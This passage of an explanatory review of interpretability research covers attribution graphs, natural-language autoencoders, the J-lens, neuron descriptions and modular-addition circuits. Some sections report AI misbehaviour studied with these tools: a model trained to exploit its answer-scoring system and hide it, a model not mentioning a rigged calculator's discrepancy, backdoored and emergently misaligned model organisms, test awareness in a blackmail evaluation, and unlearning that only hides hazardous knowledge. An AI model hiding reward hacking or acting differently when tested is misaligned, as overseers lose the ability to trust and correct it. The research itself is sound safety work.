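Attention is harder to explain than the MLP layers. Because the graph copies the attention patterns from the original run, it can show that a head moved information about Texas to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to the token that information came from. A head scores each pair of tokens by multiplying a vector from one with a vector from the other, so explaining a score involves pairs of features. If 50 features are active at each token, one score has 2,500 terms, and a head computes about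 half a million scores for a text of 1,000 tokens. Later in 2025, Anthropic's researchers began to break these scores down into pairs of features, which partly explains why a head attends to a token but makes the graphs larger.

Long outputs take more work to explain because each graph covers one token. At two hours per graph, explaining a 1,000-token answer would take 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. Researchers would then also have to connect the graphs, because each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next.

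### Descriptions in ordinary language

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation vector in sentences instead of a numerical code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives the vector in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second has to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

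This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to people, and some early versions drifted into gibberish while their reconstructions improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on another model's summaries of text. They then checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse. The finished autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations, so their average squared error was 20–40% of the error from always guessing the average vector.

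In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description had therefore captured something that affected the rhyme, though the edited plan was not always coherent.

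In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. This was supported by an attribution graph, in which a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. Because the two methods are quite different, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

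The method has also led researchers to facts they could check outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not.

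Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs of test awareness in a model. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two real coding sessions, 4% of the sample, met this criterion, and both were about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned a test in its output. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. But in a test of whether the model would use blackmail, this method detected less awareness than reading the model's output did, apparently because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passage.

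The descriptions often contain false details. On a passage about Korean royal records, one named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. General themes were right more often than specifics, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but not claims about the model's reasoning. The network that writes the descriptions is as hard to interpret as the model it describes, and it could add inferences of its own.

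The layer that researchers read partly determines what a description leaves out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model that Marks and colleagues had earlier trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents with a natural-language autoencoder could identify the cause of the model's odd behaviours without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders gave them no reliable help. The autoencoder that succeeded read a layer just before the middle of the model. Another version read a layer two-thirds of the way through, and its descriptions mentioned some of the odd behaviours but never the scoring system behind them. Someone who had used only the later layer could have concluded that the model contained no information about the scoring system.

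Compute also limits the method. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, the method's main training stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Writing a description for every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

### The J-lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is much cheaper to use and gives a list of words instead of sentences. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer ℓ, they measure how a small change in the residual stream h at one token affects the final state of the stream at that token and later ones. They average the result over many positions and a thousand prompts to get a single matrix, J:

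$$
J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t
$$

Multiplying an activation vector by this matrix and then by the model's unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output now or later.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the unembedding matrix directly. Suppose the final layer represents "spider" as (1, 0) and "ant" as (0, 1), and the later layers on average swap the two numbers. A middle-layer vector of (0, 1) will become (1, 0), so it stands for "spider". The J-lens would decode it correctly, but the logit lens would decode it as "ant".

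Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on questions with an unstated middle step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the readout although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the spider vector for the ant vector, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use the step before it has the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the spider vector contained a trace of "8".

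The lens can also show several steps of a computation in order. When Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top result in the readout was 21, then 42, then 49. This is close to what people want from a mechanistic explanation, but the lens shows only the intermediate results, not how the model adds or multiplies.

The words in the readout account for little of the model's activity. About 25 of the lens's vectors are active at a time, and they never explain more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Yet this small part strongly affects the model's answers in reasoning of this kind. The researchers made a vector for each middle step without using the lens, then split it into the part the lens covers and the remainder. Swapping the part the lens covers changed the answer on 61% of questions, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it on 28%. That fell to 6% when the researchers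 stopped the remainder from affecting the part the lens covers.

Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to what a method has missed. If less than a tenth of the variance can carry the main steps of an argument, researchers can't assume that the 20–40% that a natural-language autoencoder misses, or the smaller share that a good sparse autoencoder misses, is unimportant.

The model does other tasks without using the words that the lens finds. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked to name the language, the model said French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout in every case, so a word's presence there doesn't prove that the model is using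 it for the task. When the researchers removed the ten strongest vectors at each token across a wide band of layers, accuracy on questions with a middle step fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice tests barely changed.

The researchers compare this to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that a small part of the brain's activity is available to many processes at once, and that people can report only this part. They take no position on whether models have experiences. The comparison suggests that the easiest part of a model to read may be the part that handles deliberate reasoning. Reading this part would help reveal a plan that the model is working out as it goes along, but would help less with misbehaviour that training has made automatic. The researchers say that for this reason, among others, monitoring these words is not enough to make a model safe.

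The lens is also limited to concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It doesn't capture relations between words, so a readout of "dog", "man" and "bites" wouldn't show who bit whom. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers can't make sense of some readouts from later layers.

### What each method decodes and misses

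| Method | What it can decode | How researchers check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Features that are active at one point in a model | Measure reconstruction error, score descriptions, force features on or off | Rare features, the shape of curves, whatever it fails to reconstruct |
| Attribution graph | The main steps behind one token of output | Swap or remove features in the original model | Why attention heads look where they do, influence through error nodes, most prompts, long outputs |
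| Natural-language autoencoder | The themes of one activation vector | Rebuild the vector from the text, edit the text and steer the model | Which details are true, how the model computes, 20–40% of the variance |
| J-lens | Words the model is disposed to say or reason with | Swap one word's vector for another's | Concepts without a single token, relations between concepts, automatic processing, most early layers |

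## Whether each neuron has a short and accurate description

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders replace part of a model with something easier to read, but lose some of the original. Using neurons avoids this loss because their activations and columns are already in the model. Researchers still have to write a description of each neuron that is short enough to read and accurate enough to predict when it will fire and what it will do. They have tested such descriptions in several ways since 2023, and the results depend heavily on the test.

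### OpenAI's 2023 test

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) reports OpenAI's test on GPT-2 XL, in which GPT-4 described each neuron and a second model used the description to predict the neuron's activations on new text. Each description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations across tokens, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they are unrelated.

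Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 5, with the 10 on "Titanic" and the 5 on "steamship". Given the description "the Titanic", a model might predict 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0. It misses the activation on "steamship", but the correlation between the predicted and actual activations is still 0.875. If the fourth token is "iceberg" and the model wrongly predicts 8 there too, the correlation falls to 0.41.

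About 1.7% of the neurons had descriptions that scored above 0.7, which means predictions based on them accounted for roughly half the variance in the activations. This was the project's most generous measure, because the test passages included some on which the neuron was especially active. On random passages alone, about 0.2% did. A typical neuron's activation is close to zero on most tokens in a random passage, so the score depends on small fluctuations that a short description rarely covers.

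Researchers can't tell from a low score what went wrong. GPT-4 may have written a poor description, the second model may have misapplied a good one, or the neuron may have no good short description. The neuron may also have several meanings and need a description for each. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to list everything that seemed to activate a neuron, group the items into distinct meanings, and write and refine a description of each meaning. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in the layers they studied of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The average was 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

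Even with a separate description for each meaning, the average correlation was only between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model and layer. When squared, these correlations correspond to 15% and 44% of the variance. The scores aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's because the passages and models were different, but they suggest that describing each of a neuron's meanings separately doesn't by itself make the descriptions accurate.

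### Goodfire's tests of a newer model

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. Each of the model's MLP layers has 256 experts and routes each token to eight of them, plus a shared expert that processes every token.

Unlike the ReLU neurons described earlier, each neuron in this model computes two numbers from the residual stream, a gate and an "up" value. A function called SiLU leaves large positive gates almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. The neuron then multiplies the result by the up value to get its activation. If the gate is 4 and the up value is 2, the activation is about 7.9. If the up value is −2 instead, the activation is about −7.9, so one neuron can have two active poles.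 If the gate is −4, the same two up values give activations of only about −0.14 and 0.14.

The researchers first tested whether weak activations matter. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%, which is modest but not negligible. Under the early scaling law mentioned in the previous section, training with a little over half the computing power would raise the loss by about the same amount.

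This result suggests that most weak activations make little difference to how well a model predicts ordinary text, though they could still matter for particular tasks. That helps with the problem of the Titanic neuron, whose weak activations could add up to far more than its strong ones. The paper discusses restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, where the gate and the up value are both below zero, which suggests that the rise in loss doesn't capture everything the model lost.

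The 92.2% also excludes the shared expert, which the researchers left intact. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a LessWrong post published on 28 November, inneratom-ai (2026) included the shared expert's 512 neurons per layer. With these counted, Goodfire's rule keeps 832 of 4,608 neurons, or about 18%. If researchers rank all the neurons together, they need to keep about 12% for the same rise in loss. The model is therefore still sparse, but less so than if the shared expert is left out.

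In an independent study, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. If so, researchers can trace circuits without first training a sparse autoencoder, and avoid its reconstruction error.

#### How many jobs a neuron has

Tigges and colleagues then examined what neurons do when they fire strongly. They traced which earlier neurons drove each firing and which later neurons it affected, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Two passages that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if they involve the same neurons. Most of the neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

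This is a better test than deciding whether a list of passages has a common theme, because a neuron with many separate modes would fail it. The paper lists three results that would have counted against reading neurons individually: neurons rarely having identifiable roles, their strong activations having no short description, or the descriptions failing to predict their activations. This partly answers the objection that no audit could count against Cammarata's hypothesis. However, the number of modes still depends on how similar two patterns must be to count as one, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

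Describing a neuron only by its dominant mode can also be dangerous. If 2% of the Colorado neuron's strong firings were about tornadoes, a description that mentioned only Colorado would be right for the other 98%. That would be good enough for many purposes, but not for ruling out a rare behaviour.

#### How well the descriptions predict

AI agents wrote the descriptions after running experiments on each neuron. In one of several tests of these descriptions, a judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.

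Random text makes this test much easier than it sounds. A random passage is unlikely to mention Colorado or anything close to it, so even the vague description "places in America" would distinguish most passages about Colorado from random ones. Passages about Wyoming, skiing in Utah or tornadoes in Kansas would be a harder test, because the judge would need to know exactly what the neuron responds to. In OpenAI's test, however, random text made high scores harder to get, because the model had to predict the size of every activation instead of picking out the passages where the neuron fired.

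A judge with 95% accuracy can also raise many false alarms when firings are rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Out of a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950, so only about 2% of its flags would be right. In practice, false alarms on random text are probably rarer than this. If they occurred in 0.1% of passages, about half of the flags would be right.

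In a second test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation on each token where it fired strongly. The researchers ablated the neuron, which made its network's predictions worse, and then inserted the simulated activations to see how much of the damage they repaired. On average, they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired in this setup. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement would lower it by 0.008. A simulation that lowers it by 0.0058 repairs 73% of the repairable damage, but only 58% of the total.

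The remaining 27% could arise because the simulated activations have the right pattern but the wrong size, the description leaves out a rare mode, or the simulating model applies a good description incorrectly. An error in size may hardly matter to someone who wants to know what a neuron is for, but a missing mode could be exactly what they were looking for. The test also replaces one neuron while the rest of the model works as usual. If researchers replaced thousands of neurons with simulations, the errors might partly cancel out or build up from one layer to the next.

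Agents also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because an agent that had found a false pattern in a few examples probably couldn't do it. But an agent can succeed by knowing only one of a neuron's modes. If a neuron responds to both Colorado and tornadoes, a passage full of references to Colorado could produce a record activation even if the agent doesn't know about the response to tornadoes.

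All these results depend on which text the researchers use, as *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues. They are still much better evidence than the preliminary audit in Cammarata's essay, because they test whether a description predicts anything. The best-supported conclusion is that most neurons in this model have a main function when they fire strongly, and that a short description of that function is useful but incomplete.

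### What a neuron adds to the output

Most descriptions cover what makes a neuron fire, but researchers can also describe what it adds to the residual stream, because its column is fixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) does this by turning columns into lists of words with the J-lens.

Their first example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a question about a password-cracking program and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", which links two questions that otherwise have nothing obvious in common. The program is called John the Ripper. An earlier automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

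This may help explain why researchers disagree so much about how many meanings neurons have. Liu and colleagues counted about five meanings per neuron in the same family of models by grouping the conditions that activate each neuron. That method would probably give the John neuron at least two meanings, although the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases. Both counts are valid, because "John" is enough to describe what the neuron contributes, but predicting when it will fire requires knowing about password crackers and Gospels.

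Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is strong evidence that most neurons don't add arbitrary mixtures of concepts. But the model has 458,752 neurons, and if 40,000 of them had a noticeable effect on one token, 1% would be 400 neurons. The true rate may also be higher, because the J-lens could miss a second concept that has no single-token name.

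These findings fit a prediction by Linsefors (2026) in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in a well-trained model that uses nearly all of its capacity. The stream needs more compression because it has fewer dimensions. If the neurons were also in superposition, she argues, features would interfere with each other too much, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also notes that a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into separate components found fewer active components in MLP layers than there were neurons. If each neuron routinely held many unrelated features, one might expect the method to find more active components.

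#### Meanings in different layers

A second possible problem is that a vector's meaning changes as the vector moves through the model. The same column would then need a separate description for each later layer that reads it. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, so it would need about seven million descriptions instead of 459,000.

Shone and Dunlap tested whether a neuron's output means the same thing at different layers by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. If a vector that normally enters the stream at layer 12 has a similar effect when added at layer 20, the two layers probably use similar directions for the same concept. They found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a single description may usually be enough. However, even a small change in meaning could matter to a later neuron that distinguishes between closely related concepts.

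#### Facts that many neurons share

Facts are harder to locate. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so researchers could still tell what each one contributed. For example, to answer a question about the fourth Gospel, a model might combine neurons for the Bible, apostles and the name John.

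Such combinations, like that of the neurons for bridges and San Francisco, would let a model store many more facts than it has neurons, even if every neuron had one clear function. They also let other neurons compensate when one is ablated, so a neuron can have an accurate description even if ablating it doesn't change the answer.

### Using neurons to find and change behaviour

An imperfect description can still be useful, so another way to judge neurons is by what researchers can do with them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons from open models, without any labelled examples. The choice was based on the text that activated the neurons, their automated descriptions and the words they added.

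The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still, which is unsurprising because they can learn the definition of "harmful" that their labels reflect. A neuron for poison might fire on a chemistry lesson, a murder mystery and a request for help with killing someone, while a trained classifier can learn that only the last is harmful. Neurons would be more useful for detecting a new kind of misuse that nobody has collected examples of.

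Neurons did relatively better at steering, where they worked about as well as trained methods. A neuron's column is a kind of steering vector, which the model adds when the neuron fires. Researchers can add the same vector themselves to control the model, and can directly test the neuron's description by checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the description predicts.

Shone and Dunlap also compared models with versions that had received further training, one neuron at a time. Some of these were "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it. They included:

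- models with backdoors, which behave differently when they see a particular trigger
- models with emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely
- models that had picked up a trait through subliminal learning, from another model's output that seemed to have nothing to do with it

The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in these models. The further training tended to reuse functions their neurons already had, so a catalogue of a model's neurons might remain useful after developers modify the model.

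The researchers also studied "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They used WMDP-cyber, a set of questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, to test models that had been through unlearning. Most of the methods they examined seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resembled backdoors. An incomplete account of the neurons was enough to reveal this, while a developer who looked only at the lower test scores could easily think the knowledge was gone.

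### Whether larger models are easier to read

Cammarata is optimistic partly because he thinks neurons become narrower and easier to recognise as models grow. Earlier evidence from vision models suggested otherwise. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel showed people images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then asked them which of two new images would activate it more strongly. Across more than 130,000 responses covering 767 units in nine models, neither larger models nor larger training datasets made units easier to understand. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1).

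The study is good evidence that progress in image recognition didn't automatically make networks more legible. It is weaker evidence about size alone, because the models also differed in design. The participants had no information about how a unit connected to the rest of the network, and no AI agents to run experiments for them. Cammarata's retrained versions of InceptionV1 isolate the effect of size better, but he judged their legibility himself.

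Another study, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, suggests that neurons aren't always the best units for explanation, even in a small network. It compared the neurons of AlexNet, an influential 2012 vision model, with its principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Each component can involve many neurons. The components gave more complete explanations that were also easier to understand. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet, like the original InceptionV1, lacks the later improvements that he thinks make neurons cleaner, but the result is still a reason not to assume that neurons are best in every network.

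For language models, the broadest test of scale comes from inneratom-ai. Goodfire had measured sparsity in only one model, so inneratom-ai measured it in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. For each model, they found the share of neurons they had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the same as in Goodfire's test. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that they use all their MLP neurons on every token instead of choosing between experts:

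| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion weights | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The number needed rose partly because the largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers and the smallest has 18. But the number needed in an average layer also rose about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600.

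The falling share gives some support to the claim that neurons become more specialised, but the rising number makes a full account of how the model handles one token longer. Reading a 20-word description of every neuron involved, at 250 words a minute, would take about 19 hours for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 380 hours for the largest. A larger model could therefore be harder to understand as a whole even if its individual neurons are easier to interpret.

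The comparison may exaggerate how much harder the larger model is to interpret, because a 2.9% rise from its lower loss still leaves it much better than the smaller model. If it only had to match the smaller model's performance, it would probably need far fewer neurons than the table shows. The strongest activations also aren't necessarily the most useful, so a better way of choosing neurons might reduce the numbers for every model.

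The shares are harder to reconcile with the idea that each neuron mainly has one narrow job. If the largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons on each token, then the average neuron is needed on more than one token in five. Text about Colorado, or any other narrow subject, is much rarer than that. Some neurons with broad jobs, such as tracking grammar, may be needed almost all the time and raise the average. Unless they explain the high average, many of the activations the model needs must come from neurons doing something other than the job in their description.

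The model that Goodfire tested looks much more specialised. For each token, it keeps 320 of the 131,072 neurons in a layer's 256 experts, so the average expert neuron is needed on about one token in 400. But part of this specialisation may come from the router, the component that decides which experts process each token. If a router sends mostly punctuation to one expert, that expert's neurons will respond most strongly to punctuation, even if they would also have responded to many other things.

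In two other models with experts, inneratom-ai found evidence of this effect. The neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. They looked almost as selective when the researchers sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The effect could be smaller in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, but the researchers hadn't yet run this check on it.

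This affects how widely Goodfire's results apply more than whether they are useful. If a router reliably sends similar tokens to the same neurons, researchers can include its decisions in their descriptions, which would then have to cover both when the model uses an expert and when a neuron inside that expert fires. Researchers still need to test how accurate the descriptions are for dense models of different sizes, because counting the necessary neurons doesn't show how many of them a person could understand.

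## Whether understanding the parts gives understanding of the whole

Even a perfect description of every neuron wouldn't necessarily explain how the neurons work together. Small networks are best for studying this problem, because researchers can examine every part and often try every input. Searching for circuits is also easy in a network of 16 neurons, which form only 65,536 possible sets, despite the worst-case theorems about large networks. If researchers still can't explain a network this small, the reason must be something other than the number of parts.

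### A network that learned to add

The best-known success involves a network that does modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, the answer to 50 + 80 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. The network has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and there are only 12,769 possible questions. The network trained on 30% of them and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

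The network arranges the 113 numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Each number takes up about 3.19°, so 50 is at 159.3° and 80 is at 254.9°. The two angles add up to 414.2°, which is a full turn plus 54.2°, the position of 17. The network needs no extra step to take the remainder, because a full turn leads back to the same place.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. Adding the coordinates of two points doesn't add their angles, so the network has to use trigonometric identities:

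$$
\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y
$$

$$
\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y
$$

For 50 and 80, the first identity gives (−0.935)(−0.261) − (0.354)(−0.965), or about 0.59, which is the cosine of 54.2°. A linear map can't multiply one input by another, so the attention and MLP layers do the multiplication together, according to Nanda and colleagues.

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where a and b are the two inputs and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The right answer scores 1. On the 113-hour clock, however, 18 would score 0.998, which is almost as high. The network solves this by using five circles, on which the step from one number to the next is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large, and adding up the scores. If all five circles had equal weight, some of the scores for 50 + 80 would be:

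| Possible answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

On the first circle, 25 scores almost as high as the right answer, 17, but the second circle almost rules 25 out. The next-highest overall scores after 17 belong to 33 and 1, which are each 16 away from it and score about half as much.

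The experiments support this account well. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else cut its loss by 70%. The researchers also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas that each used one frequency, and the network's accuracy didn't change. Four more networks, trained from different random weights, used the same method with three or four circles each.

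The explanation also showed why the network suddenly got better at new questions during training. It had memorised its training examples within about 1,400 passes through the data, but didn't do well on new questions until around pass 10,000. The researchers measured how well it did with only the five frequencies, and found that it had been building the circular method gradually for thousands of passes. The sudden improvement came when it got rid of what it had memorised.

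An accurate description of one neuron is that its activation rises and falls 42 times as an input goes from 0 to 112. Someone could have hundreds of descriptions like this and not realise that the network adds. The trigonometric identities connect these descriptions, and the researchers could recognise the identities because mathematicians had discovered them long before.

### More than one explanation

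A similar network may add in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They reported that some of these networks used a different method from the one Nanda's team had described. They called the earlier method the Clock and the other the Pizza.

The Pizza method takes the point midway between the two inputs instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 8 and 8 is at 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and 2 and 8 are opposite each other, so both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can work out the answer from the line the midpoint falls on. This requires an absolute value rather than multiplication of the inputs, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x|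 = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The method fails when the two inputs are opposite each other on the clock. The sums 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but the midpoint of each pair is at the centre. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle of 59, but some are nearly opposite, which is enough to cause errors, and the network compensates by using several circles. A Pizza network got 32.8% of answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

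The networks that used the Pizza method had fixed attention, so they gave both inputs equal weight. Zhong and colleagues isolated three circles in one of them and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Transformers with ordinary attention seemed to use the Clock. The researchers concluded that small changes in a network's design can change which algorithm it learns, and that some networks run several imperfect versions at once.

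Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the published Clock and Pizza models and studied all the neurons of one frequency together. In both models, the inputs to these neurons formed the same filled disc, as they should if the network adds the two points' coordinates instead of their angles. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. If they are right, the field's best-known explanation correctly describes the circles and the final scores but is at least partly wrong about how the network computes the scores from the circles.

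*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) offers a more abstract account that covers both methods. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each circle gives the network less precise information of this kind. For 50 + 80, the first circle leaves 17, 9 and 25 as strong candidates, and the second rules out 9 and 25. The account predicts that the number of circles should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers found this in transformers of both types and in networks without attention.

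A network can therefore have several correct explanations at different levels of detail. The Clock and the Pizza are both ways of carrying out the more abstract algorithm, but they give conflicting accounts of the same intermediate step. Both methods add correctly, so a network's answers alone can't show which one it uses. Zhong and colleagues had to look at the score the network gave the right answer, which is lower for inputs far apart on the circle in the Pizza method but not in the Clock method.

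The dispute also matters for larger models, because if similar networks learned unrelated algorithms, explaining one model would help very little with the next. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that circular arrangements of numbers appear in many studies of modular addition, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a model that adds numbers shown as images. The broad outline seems to carry over between networks, at least for this task. Findings have been less consistent for networks that learn to combine permutations (ways of reordering a list). McCracken and colleagues recount that one team explained these networks by extending the Clock, and a second team found a different mechanism under identical conditions.

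### Measuring an explanation by the proof it allows

Researchers need a way to judge an explanation other than by whether it sounds convincing. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a model to prove that the model has at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof short and the proven minimum close to the model's real accuracy.

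Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. Given 3, 17, 9 and 16, the head puts about 77% of its attention on 17 and nearly all the rest on 16, so the model answers 17.

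Without an explanation, the obvious proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million inputs, but the explanation allows shortcuts. The head copies a weighted average, so a mixture of small numbers can't distort the model's output more than the worst of them would alone. If the model gives the right answer for (5, 5, 40, 20), (9, 9, 40, 20) and a few similar inputs, it must also give the right answer for (5, 9, 40, 20), so nobody has to run that input.

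The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. These four show the pattern:

| Strategy | Accuracy guaranteed | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Run only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also treat sufficiently small numbers as a group | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also replace two of the model's matrices with simpler ones | 61.0% | 2 million |

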